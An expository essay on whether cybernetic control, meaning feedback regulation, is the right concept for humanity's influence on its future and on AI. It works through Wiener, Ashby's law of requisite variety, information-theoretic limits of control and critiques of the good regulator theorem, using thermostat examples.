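# Whether control is the right concept for human influence on complex systems

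## What control means in cybernetics

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" is the worry that people will lose the ability to direct what AI systems do or, more broadly, that humanity will lose its say over its own future. Policy writers have mostly tried to define the narrower worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) applies the term to AI models that diverge from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired results. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a trade-press summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes an AI system that operates beyond anyone's control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions and found that some define loss of control by lost oversight and others by the lack of a clear path back to control. *Strengthening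 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the think tank RAND, urges governments and developers to agree on a shared definition.

These formulas describe how control is lost, but they don't explain what a person, a company or a species has while it still has control. "Beyond anyone's control" uses the word that needs explaining. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, defines control exactly. The definition is awkward for anyone who talks of humanity losing control of its future, because it is far from obvious that humanity ever had control in that sense.

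### Feedback in the service of a purpose

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues coined the field's name from the Greek for "steersman", which is also the source of the English "governor". Wiener (1948) recounts in *Cybernetics* that he came to the subject through wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun has to point at where the plane will be. That depends on how both the gunner and the pilot act, so Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow needed to explain how people make deliberate movements. They settled on feedback, in which the nervous system compares the wanted movement with the actual one and uses the difference as a new input to bring the actual movement closer to the wanted one.

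Wiener's example is picking up a pencil. A person decides to pick up the pencil, not which muscles to contract, and most people could not name the muscles. At each instant, the nervous system receives a report of how far the hand still has to go. Some diseases destroy that report, and the patient cannot pick up the pencil even though the muscles are strong and healthy. With certain injuries to the cerebellum, the report arrives but the correction is out of proportion, so the hand swings past the pencil, swings back too far, and ends up oscillating violently. A badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house oscillate in much the same way.

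A railway signalman's work shows why control requires communication. He pulls levers that set distant switches and signals. A switch may have frozen in place, or snow may have bent a signal arm, so each one sends an indication of its true position back to the tower. Without it, he would not know whether the levers had worked. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) summarise Wiener's idea of control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal or purpose.

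Wiener meant this definition to apply very widely. In 1943 he, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had published a paper on purposeful behaviour. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they argued that one analysis could cover self-correcting machines, organisms and intentional action in general. A definition broad enough to cover both furnaces and nervous systems should also help us understand parliaments, so it is fair to ask whether a society controls anything.

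### The five parts of regulation

Applying the idea to an unfamiliar case requires a list of things to look for. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives a five-part list while developing the "good regulator" theorem, which ties successful regulation to having a model of what one regulates. Conant and Ashby credit the list to Gerd Sommerhoff, who published it in a 1950 book on theoretical biology. The table applies the list to a house with a thermostat and to one of Conant and Ashby's own cases, a hunter firing at a pheasant.

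| | Part | House with a thermostat | Hunter and pheasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Disturbances: events that tend to push outcomes away from the wanted set | A cold night, an open door, strong sun | The bird's angle, the hunter's posture, wind, light |
| S | Regulated system: what the regulator acts on | The air and walls of the rooms | The dynamics of bird and gun |
| R | Regulator: the part whose actions offset the disturbances | The thermostat and the furnace it switches | What goes on in the hunter's brain |
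| Z | Outcomes: everything that could happen | Every possible indoor temperature | Hits and misses |
| G | Good set: the outcomes that count as success | 19 to 21°C | Hits |

Someone opens the front door on a January evening (D). The air inside cools (S), the thermostat switches on the furnace (R), and the cooling and heating together determine the indoor temperature (Z). Any temperature between 19 and 21°C is in G.

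One such success does not make a regulator. Conant and Ashby require that the outcome land in G for every value of D. Write φ(d) for what a disturbance d does to the regulated system, ρ(d) for the regulator's response to it, and ψ for the rule that combines the two into an outcome. Then R is a good regulator when

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G for every d in D.

Suppose that without heating, the house would be 12°C on a cold night and 17°C on a mild one. A furnace that adds 8 degrees on the cold night and 3 on the mild one keeps the house at 20°C both times. A furnace that always adds 8 degrees gives 20°C on the cold night but 25°C on the mild one, so it fails to hold the temperature steady. It is as powerful as the first furnace, but its output doesn't depend on the disturbance.

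Membership in G is only one way to score success. When outcomes fall on a numerical scale, an engineer may want their root-mean-square deviation to be small. Conant and Ashby use entropy, Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), summed over the outcomes z. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Two equally likely outcomes give one bit, and a single certain outcome gives zero. Entropy is useful because it works even when one can only classify outcomes, as with the species of fish in a trawler's net.

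Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a desirable outcome. If a house stays at exactly 5°C all winter, its temperature has zero entropy, but the occupants are too cold. In his earlier textbook, Ashby said a thermostat should keep the temperature within close limits, and that those limits should be the desired ones. Low entropy meets only the first requirement, so somebody still has to choose the limits.

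Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, deliberately sets aside the question of who chooses the goals and takes them as given from outside throughout the book. Before discussing any regulation, he writes, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". He still separates control from regulation by giving the chooser, C, a different role from the regulator, R. In the house, C is the resident who turns the dial and R is the thermostat that holds the room at the chosen setting. If R regulates perfectly, C can have any temperature on the dial whatever the weather. C's control therefore depends on R's regulation, and a disconnected dial would give the resident no control over the temperature.

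### Acting after the error and acting before it

An ordinary thermostat responds to an open door only after the room has begun to cool, because it detects the disturbance only through its effect on the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation. In cause-controlled regulation, the regulator senses the disturbance itself and acts before the outcome deviates.

A cow regulates its temperature both by correcting errors and by acting before they occur. A centre in its brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this error-controlled reflex starts only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising with no preliminary fall, because the skin senses the cold and the nervous system starts the heating before the blood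 can cool. Conant and Ashby treat the error-controlled reflex as a reserve for whatever the skin's response misses.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" calls error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". Ashby's textbook gives the simplest version of the reason. An error-controlled regulator learns about disturbances only through their effect on the outcome, so the better it holds the outcome constant, the less information it gets. If it ever held the outcome perfectly constant, it would have nothing left to respond to. Some variation therefore has to remain, and H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, cannot fall to zero.

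Error control acts only after an error has occurred, but in practice this is usually a minor problem. Most deviations grow gradually, and a small error can give enough warning to prevent a large one. In Principia Cybernetica's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001), Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn give the example of a sensitive thermostat, which may start heating when the room is a tenth of a degree too cold, a difference nobody in the room will notice. Error control fails badly where the harm comes all at once. Their example is a person who sees someone aiming a gun and needs to move before being shot.

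Cause control also has a weakness, which is that no set of sensors can detect every possible disturbance. Heylighen and Joslyn imagine adding an outdoor sensor that starts the heating as soon as the weather turns cold. If someone inside has switched on the oven, the sensor can't detect the extra heat, and the room overheats. When nothing checks the result, small errors like this accumulate. Cause control can be perfect in principle, but a regulator that has to last also needs feedback from the outcome.

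### Influence without regulation

A rock that breaks off a cliff can dam a stream, flatten a barn and alter a valley for centuries, but it doesn't regulate anything. Its motion doesn't tend to return to any set of outcomes, and nothing in it detects a gap between where it is heading and where it "should" land. If a tree deflects it, it lands somewhere else. A thermostat has a trivial effect on the world by comparison, yet it regulates because it adjusts the heating to counter disturbances and keep the temperature near its set point.

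In Principia Cybernetica's *Control* (1996), Valentin Turchin and colleagues describe the same contrast as an asymmetry. The controller can change the controlled system in any way, and even destroy it, but the controlled system affects the controller only by changing the controller's perception of it. The controller compares that perception with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. The rock can change or destroy another system, but it neither perceives that system nor acts toward a goal.

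A thick wall is a harder case, because it evens out swings in temperature without sensing anything. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, count this passive damping, or buffering, among the basic methods of regulation. But they define control as the maintenance of a goal by *active* compensation of perturbations, which excludes the wall. That seems the right place to draw the line, because a wall alone cannot keep a room warmer than the average outdoors, even if the occupants want it warmer. Chin and colleagues add that people can reliably get what they want without controlling it, as they do when the sun rises every morning.

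Neither large effects nor welcome outcomes establish control. Humanity has had large effects on its own future without necessarily controlling it. For example, people who burned coal in the nineteenth century helped to warm the planet in the twenty-first, but hardly any of them were trying to bring about a particular temperature.

### The argument about humanity's future

Set the cybernetic definition beside the talk of losing control, and an argument suggests itself:

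1. Control is feedback regulation.
2. Only what has had control can lose or regain it.
3. Humanity does not regulate its own future.
4. So talk of humanity losing or regaining control of its future rests on a false premise.

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward A. Lee concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He asks who "we" are, and finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd. He also argues that technology evolves more than anyone designs it. Software engineers introduce mutations, and users, existing tools and the surrounding culture determine which of them spread. Lee cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that Breton boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, so the sea shapes the boats.

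That supplies premise 3 and relies on premise 2. Premise 1 is an addition to Lee's argument, since he never ties control to feedback regulation. He compares control to steering a car, and asks whether steering technology is like driving on a fixed network of roads or on a map that changes with every turn. He also thinks people can still "nudge" the process, as they can gently redirect a supertanker. This is an odd image to end on, because watching a ship's heading and nudging it again when it drifts is feedback, and steering a ship is the example from which cybernetics took its name. Nudging the ship without watching its heading is closer to the example of the rock.

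Premise 3 has to be true of the past as well as the present, because otherwise humanity could once have regulated its future and since lost that ability. The conclusion is only about humanity's future as a whole. Even if all three premises are true, an operator who can monitor one AI model and shut it down may well have control of that model, and may well lose it.

All three premises are in dispute. Chin and colleagues reject premise 1. They think engineering definitions fit a nuclear power plant better than a schoolteacher or a political party, though either of these can be in control. They instead define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People who accept the cybernetic picture also need to read premise 1 carefully. When the cow's skin senses cold air, its body produces heat in response to the cold rather than to an error in blood temperature, so on a strict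 reading of "feedback" the best regulation Conant and Ashby describe would not count as control. Read charitably, premise 1 refers to regulation in general, with feedback as the part every lasting regulator needs.

The objection to Premise 2, which looks like a truism about the word "lose", is that it treats control as something one either has or lacks. For Chin and colleagues, control comes in degrees and at different levels, and one group may have it where another does not. On that view, humanity could lose a good deal of control without ever having had all of it. Lee's later *Are We In Control?* (2024) comes somewhat closer to this view by asking to what extent humans control the development of technology.

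Premise 3 is a claim about how societies work. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, gives one reason to doubt it in a post on control in social systems. Markets, laws and languages already coordinate people without anyone being in charge. When enough people find the results undesirable, and political institutions allow collective action, they can use public policy to change the processes responsible. The group calls this "a high-level feedback mechanism". In Conant and Ashby's terms it is error-controlled, since it starts from results that people already dislike. The group concedes that policymakers have imperfect knowledge and their own interests, and work within existing institutions. A defender of premise 3 could accept that this kind of feedback works when a government manages inflation, but deny that it lets humanity control its next thousand years.

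## What a regulator needs: variety, information and speed

A regulator can fail because it is badly designed. It can also fail because it has too few possible responses, gets too little information or reacts too late, and rearranging its parts won't fix these problems. The same limits apply to parliaments and thermostats, so they bear on whether humanity *could* regulate its own future, not just whether it does.

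### Ashby's game

Ashby presented the first limit as a game between two players. D, the source of disturbances, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is in the set of good outcomes.

Suppose D picks the weather and R picks the heating. The weather alone would leave a house at one of nine temperatures, from 12 to 20°C. The furnace has three settings, which add 1, 4 or 7 degrees. The good set is 19 to 21°C. Bold type marks R's winning replies.

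| Unheated house | Low (+1) | Medium (+4) | High (+7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 13 | 16 | **19** |
| 13°C | 14 | 17 | **20** |
| 14°C | 15 | 18 | **21** |
| 15°C | 16 | **19** | 22 |
| 16°C | 17 | **20** | 23 |
| 17°C | 18 | **21** | 24 |
| 18°C | **19** | 22 | 25 |
| 19°C | **20** | 23 | 26 |
| 20°C | **21** | 24 | 27 |

R can win whatever the weather, but the indoor temperature still takes three values, and R cannot reduce that number to two with only three settings. This is because the table assumes that, under a fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so no number appears twice in the same column. Since nine kinds of day share three settings, at least one setting must serve three or more kinds of day, and those days end at different temperatures. In general, if there are *d* disturbances and *r* responses, at least *d*/*r* outcomes remain.

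This is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable states or responses. Ashby summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety". A resident who insisted on exactly 20°C would get it in only three of the nine kinds of weather, and would need nine settings to get it in all of them. A more powerful furnace with three settings would do no better, because the law concerns the number of responses, not their strength.

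Counting treats every kind of day alike, though some are commoner than others. Entropy takes account of that. The assumption about columns becomes H(Z|R) ≥ H(D|R): once the response is fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(Z|R) ≤ H(R) + H(Z).

The first two expressions are equal because each is the joint entropy of D and R. The last step holds because knowing R cannot, on average, make Z more uncertain. If the regulator is deterministic, meaning that it always answers the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero and the chain reduces to

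H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

With nine equally likely kinds of day, H(D) is about 3.17 bits. Three equally used settings remove 1.58 bits, leaving 1.58 bits as three equally likely temperatures. Varied behaviour helps only if it depends on the disturbance. A furnace that picked among its settings at random, with equal probability, would have the same H(R), but H(R|D) would be just as large and cancel it, so the furnace would remove none of the weather's variety.

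### How a simple regulator can be enough

A regulator can be simpler than the system it regulates, although people often take the law to mean that it must be as complex. In the furnace example, three settings were enough for nine kinds of weather because the resident would accept any of three temperatures. A regulator needs less variety when its goal allows a wider range of outcomes.

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn reject a popular version of the law, which holds that a controller's variety must equal or exceed that of the perturbations, because it ignores buffering, the passive damping that a wall provides. The law becomes V(Z) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is the logarithm of variety and K is the part that buffering absorbs. If the owner insulates the house so well that the nine kinds of weather leave it at only 18, 19 or 20°C, the furnace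 can stay on its low setting all the time without anyone having to sense anything.

Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. It copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, speeding up its random movements or slowing them down. They still advise maximising internal variety because the possible perturbations are unlimited. That may be a sensible precaution, but it does not follow from the law of requisite variety, which sets only the minimum variety needed for a given set of disturbances and a given goal.

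Ashby also argued that the main obstacle to regulating a large system is the variety of its disturbances, not its size. This variety is often smaller than it looks because disturbances follow patterns, which he called constraints. In his example, a heated water bath may be disturbed by a draught, sunshine or a cold flask. If 400 such events occur in a year, there are 3 to the power 400 possible sequences, a number with 191 digits. The bath needs only three responses, however, because the same three disturbances recur and it can deal with them one at a time. Likewise, a forest, an economy or an AI system is not necessarily impossible to regulate just because it has vastly more states than its regulator.

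Repetition doesn't help a regulator prepare for an event that happens only once. Ashby's example was an observatory preparing for a supernova, which its director could expect to see at most once. The director would have to write out the table beforehand, with every possibility for the star's position, the time of day and the spectrum, and check that the observatory had a response to each. Anyone who hopes to regulate a civilisation's future faces some disturbances that recur, like the draught, and some that happen once, like the supernova. For those that happen once, people may not know which possibilities to list.

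### Attenuating and amplifying variety

Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, thought a manager's problem was that a market always generates more variety than a firm can respond to. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) recommends attenuating the greater variety, amplifying the lesser, or doing both. A shoemaker attenuates customers' variety by selling ten sizes instead of measuring every foot, while a head office amplifies its own by letting fifty branch managers settle complaints on the spot.

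Attenuation can fail without anyone noticing. A manager who reads only the average delay across fifty branches no longer sees how they differ, although they vary as much as before. This does no harm if every branch would get the same instruction anyway, but if one branch needs more staff and another needs a new supplier, the average leaves out the information needed to respond well.

Amplification can also fail, because a long list of possible responses is useless if the organisation cannot transmit them. Beer applied requisite variety to the two parties, the channels that carry messages, and the "transducers" that translate messages across a boundary. Variety in a channel does not make up for a lack of variety in the action at the end of it. He observed that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. Finer diagnosis could not improve how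 an illness was managed if every diagnosis led to one of the same few treatments.

Some short messages carry a lot of information. A map reference picks out one place among thousands, because the recipient has the map. Beer contrasts it with an order to cut all stocks by 10 per cent, which doesn't help a warehouse adapt the cut to its own circumstances.

Ashby applied his law to dictatorship and concluded that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had a power of regulation that "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". Ashby admitted that this might prove false and thought its chief virtue was that it was exact. Beer's amplification complicates the conclusion, because officials turned a few orders into millions of acts and so gave Hitler enormous influence. However, much of the variety in those acts came from the officials, who fitted the orders to particular cases.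 On this reading, Hitler regulated the country only so far as they fitted the orders as he would have wished.

Beer made equally sweeping claims about democracies. He wrote that monetary controls lack the requisite variety to regulate the economy, and that the same is true of tax laws for dealing with evasion and police procedures for dealing with crime. He didn't count the variety of the controls or of what they were supposed to regulate. Whether the claims hold also depends on the goal. A central bank that wants only to keep inflation within a band needs much less variety than one that wants to regulate the whole economy.

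In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) objects that the supposed law is a limited tautology, and that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of contrary phenomena. Beer replied to such critics that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong". Ashby had already granted that his law did not depend on experiment, since it concerns what arrangements are possible in a table. The inequality is indeed a theorem, but applying it to a particular economy or police force requires evidence that the case satisfies its assumption, and Beer offers little. Dewhurst also warns that designers who rely on the law may miss other options, which seems right. For example, an engineer who thinks only of adding settings to a furnace may not consider insulating the house.

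### What the regulator can find out

A thermostat must distinguish nine kinds of day to make full use of nine settings. Ashby therefore restated his law in terms of communication: a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He noted the parallel with Claude Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information it can carry.

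In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can telegraph one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty rudder positions each second. Together these controls can carry about 6.3 bits per second (0.63 from the telegraph and 5.64 from the wheel). Experience shows that they are normally sufficient, so the disturbances the crew must counter, such as gusts, traffic and shoals, normally amount to no more than that rate.

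The source of the information also matters. Conant (1969) showed in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* that error control, in which the regulator responds to errors in the outcome, always leaves some entropy in the outcome. Conant and Ashby's low opinion of error control is based on this result.

A boat shows where the leftover entropy comes from. Each minute a gust pushes it one metre to the left or right, with equal odds. The helmsman cannot see gusts coming, so he steers back by however far the boat is off its line, but meanwhile the next gust arrives. His steering keeps the boat from wandering further and further away, but it is always one metre off on one side or the other, which leaves one bit of entropy. If a lookout called out each gust in time, the helmsman could cancel it and keep the boat on its line.

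Conant described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that take advantage of constraints in the sequence of disturbances. If one gust to the left tended to follow another, the helmsman could treat the first as a warning and steer against the next in advance. The more predictable the gusts, the less entropy he would have to leave in the outcome.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), worked out how much an observation can be worth. Let ΔH_open be the most entropy that a controller can remove from a system while acting blind, and ΔH_closed the amount it can remove after observing the system. Then

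ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where I(X;C), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the controller's state C carries about the system's state X. Each bit the controller learns removes at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their simplest example is a binary digit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. It is like a lamp in another room that is as likely to be on as off, with a button that switches it to the opposite state. A person who cannot see the lamp will be as unsure of its state as before, whether or not they press the button, but seeing it gives them one bit of information, which is enough to make certain that the lamp is off. If the button could only turn the lamp off, nobody would need to look. The term ΔH_open covers this case, in which a single action forces different states into one.

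According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended this analysis to more general, convex cost functions. The analysis therefore also covers some regulators that engineers judge by something other than entropy.

Some systems can be controlled only with a continuing supply of information. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so uncertainty about the state increases by an average factor of 2^λ at each step. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action leaves the system chaotic, the controller needs at least λ bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing, where λ is the value for the least chaotic action. If uncertainty doubles at each step under that action, the controller needs at least one bit per step.

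Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a similar result for noisy systems that run continuously. Information must reach the control action at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to grow if control stopped. They apply this to a digit that flips itself at random. Give the lamp a loose switch that flips once an hour on average. To keep the lamp off for a fraction *p* of the time, the controller then needs at least

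(2*p* − 1) log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)) bits per hour.

That is 0.5 bits for a lamp that is off 70 per cent of the time, 2.5 bits for 90 per cent and 6.5 bits for 99 per cent. The figure grows without limit as *p* approaches 100 per cent, so perfect control is impossible and getting close to it takes a lot of information. But Leighton and colleagues show that the best control can need no information if the aim is a wider spread of states than the system would settle into by itself. They cite an estimate that bacteria navigating by chemical signals use on the order of a hundredth of a bit per second.

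### Acting on old news

Information also goes stale. Let x(t) be the error at step t, say the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and let the regulator correct a fraction *k* of the error it reads. With a fresh reading, x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t), and *k* = 1 removes the whole error in one step. If the reading is one step old, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

Start with the room one degree too warm for two steps running, and let nothing else disturb it.

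| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with *k* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error with *k* = 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

With *k* = 1, the room reaches the right temperature at step 2, but the regulator is still responding to the old error, so it cools the room again and overshoots. The temperature then repeats the same cycle every six steps and never settles, although the regulator has ample power and accurate readings, and no new disturbance has occurred. With *k* = 0.25, the error dies away without overshooting. Values between 0.25 and 1 overshoot and then settle, while any value above 1 makes the swings grow.

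Longer delays require gentler corrections. If the reading is *m* steps old, the error dies away only when *k* is positive and less than 2cos(*m*π/(2*m*+1)). This limit is 2 for a current reading, 1 for a delay of one step and about 0.15 for a delay of ten. But with gentler corrections, errors last longer, and new disturbances can arrive before the regulator has dealt with the old ones.

Chin and colleagues' account of requisite variety includes reaction time and how often a system can intervene. They also list lagging indicators and mistimed actions among the ways a control loop fails. The regulator with *k* = 1 has both problems, since it acts on old readings and cools a room that no longer needs cooling.

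Instead of correcting more gently, a regulator can get its information sooner. Ashby's examples include the myelin sheaths that speed signals along nerves, and the cables that let a port prepare for a perishable cargo before the ship arrives. Where nobody can shorten the delay, the regulator has to correct more gently. In this simple model, a legislature that adjusts a policy every year using ten-year-old figures must correct less than about 15 per cent of the measured error each time, or its corrections will keep the problem swinging back and forth.

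## What the good regulator theorem proves

Limits on variety, information and speed apply to any regulator, whatever its internal structure. In 1970 Conant and Ashby made a claim about that structure in a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem they proved is much weaker than the title and won't support the argument about humanity's future. The title would matter a great deal to that argument if it were true as it stands, because anyone could then show that a society doesn't regulate itself by showing that it has no adequate model of itself.

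### The claim of 1970

By 1970 engineers and scientists were modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banks. They hoped the models would help, but a sceptical sponsor could still call the work a waste of time. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that modelling was necessary, so that someone designing a control system for an airport could begin with a model without worrying that it would prove useless. Their larger aim concerned the brain. If every successful regulator has to be a model, then a brain that regulates for its owner's survival has to model its surroundings, and neurologists can look for that model. The paper ends by declaring that the brain must do this and that the question is closed.

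Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is obviously a model, but a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights is one too, and so is a subway map that gets only the connections right. An electric current can model the flow of groundwater under Arizona. They found no natural boundary where models stop, and the mathematical notion of isomorphism didn't supply one, because it also has many definitions. They conceded that an author with this much freedom might make "practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" true by adjusting the definitions. They chose one definition that they thought worth a theorem, but it is a very weak one.

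### The set-up and the proof

The regulated system is in state *s* with probability p(s). The regulator sees the state and gives response *r* with probability p(r|s), so its response may be random. The state and the response together determine the outcome, z = ψ(r, s). p(S) and ψ are fixed, and the designer chooses only p(R|S). A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) would give the outcome a lower entropy, H(Z). This criterion does not use the good set G, which is central to Conant and Ashby's account of regulation.

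The main step in the proof is a lemma showing that if an optimal regulator gives different responses to the same state at different times, those responses must all lead to the same outcome.

To see why, suppose they don't. In some state *s*, the regulator sometimes picks r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to z₂. Counting all the states together, let z₁ have probability *p* and z₂ probability *q*, with *p* at least as large as *q*. Now let the regulator pick r₁ slightly more often in state *s* and r₂ slightly less, so that a probability Δ moves from z₂ to z₁. Only two terms of H(Z) change, and the entropy changes at the rate

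dH/dΔ = log((q − Δ)/(p + Δ)).

For any Δ above zero, the fraction is less than one and its logarithm is negative, so the entropy falls. The original regulator therefore wasn't optimal. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one makes the distribution less spread out, and a regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another for the same system state can always do this.

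The theorem follows in a few lines. An optimal regulator may choose its response to a state at random, but only from responses that lead to the same outcome. The designer can therefore keep one of those responses and drop the others without changing the outcome entropy H(Z). Once this is done for every state, the regulator has exactly one response to each, so R = h(S) for some function *h*. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

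### A furnace and three kinds of day

Suppose that cold, mild and warm days are equally common and that a furnace has three settings. The table gives ψ, the outcome for each pairing of weather and setting.

| Weather (S) | High | Low | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Too cold | Too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | Comfortable | Comfortable |
| Warm | Too hot | Too hot | Comfortable |

Here are four ways of running the furnace.

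| | Cold day | Mild day | Warm day | Outcomes | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High or low, by coin toss | Low | Off | Comfortable 5/6, too cold 1/6 | 0.65 bits |
| B | High | Low | Off | Always comfortable | 0 bits |
| C | Low | Low | Off | Comfortable 2/3, too cold 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| D | High | Low or off, by coin toss | Off | Always comfortable | 0 bits |

Furnace A keeps the house comfortable on all the mild and warm days, which make up two thirds of the total, and on half of the cold days, which make up another sixth. The entropy is (5/6)log₂(6/5) + (1/6)log₂6, or about 0.65 bits. "Comfortable" is already the more likely outcome, so by the lemma, moving probability towards it lowers the entropy. Always choosing high on cold days makes A identical to B and reduces the entropy to zero.

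Removing the coin toss is not enough. Furnace C never tosses a coin, but it always responds to cold days in the same wrong way, and its outcomes vary more than A's.

Furnace D chooses between low and off at random on mild days, but it is as good as B because both settings leave the house comfortable. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. A designer can remove it by making the furnace always choose low on mild days or always choose off. Both resulting furnaces are simplest optimal regulators, but someone who could see only the dial could tell exactly what kind of day it was from the first furnace, and only whether it was cold from the second.

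Two of the 27 ways to assign one setting to each kind of day are optimal, but all 27 are functions of S. If being a function of S makes something a model, then the other 25 are models too, including the one that turns the heating off on cold days and up to high on warm ones.

### What the title leaves out

The word "every" is wrong, as furnace D shows. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, write that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove its title's claim, even in its own terms, because it covers only the good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They credit John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing this earlier, in blog posts from 2016 and 2021. Conant and Ashby had stated this limit in their comments on the theorem, though not in the title. This is probably the least serious gap, since adding a coin toss that doesn't affect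 the house hardly makes the furnace less of a model.

The word "model" is a bigger problem. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition is so permissive that it applies to systems with no internal model. In Thobani's example, a golfer putts on ground sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's location, so the putter satisfies the theorem, but the angle carries no information about that location. The well-insulated house described earlier is a less contrived case. Its furnace can stay on low in any weather, and no other set of responses would make the temperature less uncertain.

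Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example at the opposite extreme. A regulator that only copies the system's state and outputs it would also count as a model, however complicated the system is, even though copying requires no inference. Wentworth writes that Conant and Ashby's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

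Wentworth also explains what a more careful version of the proof would establish. Suppose the regulator receives instrument readings instead of the state itself, and the readings are good enough to determine the state exactly. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it first worked out the state from the readings and then chose its response, but it need not actually work out the state. One furnace might contain a computer that infers the weather from air pressure and humidity and then looks up the right setting. Another might contain a printed table that lists the setting for each combination of readings. If the two always choose the same settings, the theorem applies equally to both, though most people would say that only the first has a model of the weather. Wentworth goes on to prove a different theorem, with extra conditions under which a regulator must store a model.

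### What the regulator sees

Another difficulty is that the proof assumes the regulator knows the exact state of the system, since its responses are drawn from p(R|S). Wentworth points out that Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that may have less information, then switch to this easier problem without noting that the two are not equivalent.

The assumption that the regulator observes S perfectly is odd for a thermostat. In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary room thermostat senses the room's temperature (Z in the post's version of the example) and never the weather (S). He concluded that the theorem leaves out every control system that senses the variable it controls, which would mean that it doesn't cover feedback.

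The post's author replied that one can unroll the loop into a chain of short time steps, each with its own state, response and outcome. Kennaway rejected this because a thermostat works in continuous time and because the unrolled chain still has no arrow from the state to the response. Conant and Ashby believed they had dealt with the matter. They argued that under error control the regulator still gets its information about the disturbance, only later and through S, and that the theorem applies to both arrangements.

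Unrolling helps more than Kennaway allows, because the room's temperature at the end of one step can be part of the system's state at the start of the next, and the thermostat does sense that. But the thermostat can't sense a draught that will arrive during the step, just as the helmsman can't see the gusts coming, so it senses only part of S when the proof requires it to sense all of S.

Kennaway also gave the practical example of precision temperature controllers. They work by a standard rule, PID, that combines the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. The controller he looked at senses only the temperature, and its manual describes nothing resembling a model. Another commenter answered that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and PID controllers are not optimal in general. That is a fair defence, but it means the theorem does not apply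 to regulators that are merely very good, which probably include nearly all those ever built or studied.

### Low entropy and success

The last gap is that the theorem counts a regulator as "good" if its outcomes have low entropy, even when those outcomes are bad, as in the house stuck at 5°C all winter. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem, gives the example of a thermostat that brings a room to 350°F (177°C) with near certainty, which makes it a very good regulator by the theorem's standard.

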